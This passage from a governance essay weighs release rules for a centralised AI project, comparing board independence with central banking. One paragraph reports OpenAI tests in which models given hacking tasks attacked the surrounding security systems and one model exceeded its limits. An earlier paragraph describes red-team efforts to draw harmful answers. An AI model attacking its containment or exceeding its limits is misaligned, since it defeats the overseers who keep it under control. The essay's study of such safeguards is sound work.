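Finke would rank accuracy first, preserving states' sovereignty second, and verifiability third. He assumes that the signatories fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. If that fear faded while AI's benefits became more attractive, verifiability would matter more, because signatories could argue that a vague condition had already been met.

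Even a precise test can be misleading. Finke describes an experiment in which testers spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from an AI system. None succeeded in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded in all ten within five days. If the original test had been the condition for release, the system would have passed.

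The default when members can't agree on the conditions also matters. Finke recommends a limit that ends after five years, during which a new organisation proposes conditions for relaxing it. If the signatories reject them, they can extend the limit by two years or end it. Because an extension also needs agreement, complete deadlock would apparently end the limit, so governments that wanted the benefits could end it by rejecting every proposal. If the limit stayed in place by default, cautious governments could keep it in the same way. For a system that might cause a catastrophe, the second kind of deadlock is easier to correct, since members can still release the system later.

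Finke would let a state withdraw from the agreement at four months' notice, but only because a country outside it might catch up. If there were no such country, he would leave out the withdrawal clause. That would suit a true monopoly, because its members could not lawfully threaten to leave to force a release.

A stricter approach puts the burden of proof on the developers. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes that technical teams in a US government project present a safety case before training a system, using it internally or giving it new permissions. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Nuclear regulators in the United States already ask reactor designers to show that they expect a large meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that nobody can yet write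 a complete safety case for AI systems much more advanced than today's, and concludes that pauses would probably be necessary. A project that followed her rule could be delayed for years, and its members might then try to change the rule.

### Promises that a developer can rewrite

Anthropic's safety policy is an example of a rule changing under pressure. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that Anthropic wrote in an early version that compliance might require research breakthroughs, and took this to imply that it would pause if its models advanced faster than its evidence that they were safe. A later version let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it.

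In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. It dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and made a pause depend on having a significant lead over competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The change shows that a rule can do little to bind a developer that is free to rewrite it. But both exceptions concern rivals, so they are evidence of race pressure. A developer with no rivals could not use the same justification, and nothing here shows that customers alone would have made Anthropic break its promise.

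A project with many members would be less free, but MacAskill's draft treaty has a similar weakness. It requires two-thirds of the votes to approve a release, to amend the treaty, or to agree on the project's scaling policy, which would contain its safety criteria. Any majority large enough to release a system could therefore change the criteria first. The treaty could instead require a larger majority to weaken the criteria, or delay such changes for a year so that members could not relax the rules for a system they were already impatient to use.

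### Why a sole issuer of money inflates too much

Governments have often dealt with a similar problem by giving control of interest rates to an independent central bank. The economists Robert Barro and David Gordon explained the problem with a simple model in 1983. Their central bank is the only issuer of money and has no rival. It dislikes inflation, but it also knows that if prices rise faster than people expected, firms will hire more workers for a while. The total cost it tries to minimise is

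cost = ½aπ² − b(π − πe)

where π is inflation, πe is the inflation people expect, a is how much the bank dislikes inflation, and b is how much it values the extra output. Once people have formed their expectations, the bank does best by choosing π = b/a, because at that point a little more inflation does as much harm as good.

Let a = 1 and b = 4, with inflation in per cent. If people expect no inflation and the bank delivers none, the loss is zero. But while people expect none, the bank could lower the loss to 8 − 16 = −8 by raising inflation to 4%, so it is tempted to break its promise. People understand this and expect 4% from the start, so when the bank produces 4%, output doesn't rise and the loss is 8. If the bank returned to zero while people still expected 4%, output would fall and the loss would be 16, so it stays at 4%.

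In 1985 the economist Kenneth Rogoff suggested appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. If the central banker's a is 2, inflation falls to 2%, and the loss, measured by the public's standard, falls from 8 to 2. But such a central banker may do too little to protect jobs when the economy needs help.

Neither Barro and Gordon nor Rogoff wrote about AI, and the AI plans described above do not use their model, so applying it here is only an analogy. A sole AI developer might promise to finish testing and then, once the benefits are within reach, prefer to release early. Expectations could make this worse, because firms that believe the project will give in will build laboratories and hire staff for an early release, and each month of delay will then cost them more. A reputation for patience would help, because firms would invest later, lose less from a delay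 and have less to complain about.

The analogy fails in one important respect, because inflation in the model brings no gain once people expect it, whereas releasing a safe system early would bring real benefits even if everyone expected it. A board as averse to early release as Rogoff's banker is to inflation could therefore do a lot of harm.

### Whether independence works

In 1993, Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 industrial countries from 1955 to 1988. Countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation and grew no more slowly. Inflation was about 3% a year in Germany and Switzerland, compared with about 8% in Spain and New Zealand. The economist Adam Posen objected that independence may not have caused the lower inflation, because where voters and banks hate inflation, as in Germany, they may demand both low inflation and an independent central bank.

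Legal independence alone is not enough. Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti found in 1992 that it did not predict low inflation in developing countries. How often governments replaced the head of the central bank was a better predictor. Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, dismissed three central bank governors in under two years between 2019 and 2021 while demanding lower interest rates, and annual inflation passed 85% in October 2022.

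Politicians can also press a central bank without dismissing anyone. President Nixon repeatedly urged Arthur Burns, the Federal Reserve chairman, to expand the money supply before the 1972 election, as Nixon's tape recordings show. The economist Thomas Drechsel used records of presidents' meetings with Federal Reserve officials to estimate the effects of such pressure over several decades. He found that it raised prices for years but did little to raise output.

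An AI board would need similar protection. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to give her proposed board the legal power to approve or stop the project's main decisions, and suggests the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board as a model for appointments. The president nominates its five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three can belong to one party. In an international project, the member countries could appoint experts for long, staggered terms and let no single government remove them.

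Finding experts for the board would be harder than in banking. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not heard of some basic ideas about catastrophic risk. People who know those ideas well tend to be more worried, so choosing members for their expertise would also tend to make the board more cautious. Governments that wanted a quick release would surely notice this and nominate other people.

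Central banks also have a big advantage because statisticians publish inflation figures every month. If a bank promises 2% inflation and delivers 5%, the public can see the miss within a year or two. Nobody can measure the risk of an AI catastrophe in this way. Suppose a board approves ten systems and believes that each carries a 1% risk of catastrophe. If the board is right, there is about a 90% chance that no catastrophe happens. If the true risk is 5% each time, that chance is still about 60%. The public would therefore learn very little about the board's judgement from ten uneventful releases.

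Tests can provide some information about risk before a disaster. OpenAI gave its models very difficult hacking tasks and checked whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. Yet weeks later OpenAI shelved Astra's planned successor, GPT-6.1, because it exceeded its limits in other tests. A board could publish figures like these regularly, but it would not know how closely they tracked the risk of catastrophe, while critics could count every month of delay.

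### Public reasons with an expiry date

A project could make the danger easier to see by publishing its reasons for waiting, as OpenAI did with Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. It gave test results and described its new safeguards shortly before the release. It has also acknowledged that its stricter security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", so outsiders could see some of the drawbacks as well as the reason.

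Publicity changes how much of the harm people notice. In an earlier example, people noticed only half of a harm of 4, so the project compared 2.7 with 2 and released too soon. If published test results made people notice three-quarters of the harm, the project would compare 2.7 with 3 and wait.

Whenever a project holds a system back, the rules could require it to state the danger, the test that would settle the matter, and a date within six months for deciding again. On that date the project would have to publish new reasons or release the system. If it publishes nothing, the system should not be released automatically, because the project would then have the same incentive to rush as drug reviewers with a deadline. It would be better to require the members to vote in public on whether to keep holding the system back.

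Regular explanations would help prevent the endless postponement that Bostrom fears, but they could also wear out the public's patience. He warns in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that if a pause comes too early and seems pointless, people may reject a later one that would help. If experts warn of danger and nothing happens, they may lose credibility even if the danger was real. A project should therefore avoid holding back weak systems merely to show that it can.

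Outside testers should help write the project's reasons for holding back, because they would be more believable than its own staff. A developer that warns that its system is dangerous also tells buyers that the system is powerful, and the developer chooses which results to publish. Outside testers would still have to leave out some details, since a full description of how a system could help someone make a weapon would itself be useful to that person.

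### The case against strong insulation

A board that can ignore public opinion can also ignore people who are dying because of its delays. Suppose a system would prevent just 1% of the world's 62 million deaths a year. Each month of needless delay would then lead to about 50,000 preventable deaths. The victims' families could not vote the board out or buy a similar system elsewhere, and if the delay were lawful, a court could do little to help them.

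A lone project also has no competitor to cut a mistaken pause short. Bostrom warns that enforcing a worldwide halt might require powerful surveillance and policing, and that an exemption for national security could push AI development into the military, where the public would know less about it.

Member governments that used a withheld system for intelligence or weapons research would gain power over everyone still waiting for its release. The rules for release should therefore cover the members' own use. They could allow testing, medical research and other approved work, and treat any other use as a release that needs the board's consent. These limits would be hard to enforce against a government that had the computers running the system on its territory.

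Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argued in *Unelected Power* (2018) that politicians should hand a task to an independent agency only if the public can monitor whether the agency meets its goal. He also thought such agencies should not make major choices about a society's values or about who gains or loses. A decision to release a powerful AI system meets both conditions poorly, because outsiders can't easily check the risk and an early date favours the old and the ill over the young and healthy.

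Splitting the decision between member governments and the board would meet part of this objection. The British government sets the inflation target, and the Bank of England chooses the interest rate it thinks will meet it. Member governments could likewise decide in advance how much risk they would accept for a given benefit, and the board could judge whether a system was within that limit. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a related split, with separate teams for estimating risk and for deciding what to do about it. The division would be less clear than in banking, because experts disagree so widely about the risk that the board could justify almost any decision.

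Governments could also keep a power to overrule the board. In extreme economic circumstances, the British Treasury can give the Bank of England instructions on interest rates for up to three months, but it has to put them before Parliament. The Bank can reverse a rate change afterwards, but nobody could get a system's weights back if a government overruled an AI board and published them. An override should therefore allow only restricted access that the project can withdraw. Governments that wanted a general release would still have to persuade the board or change the criteria.
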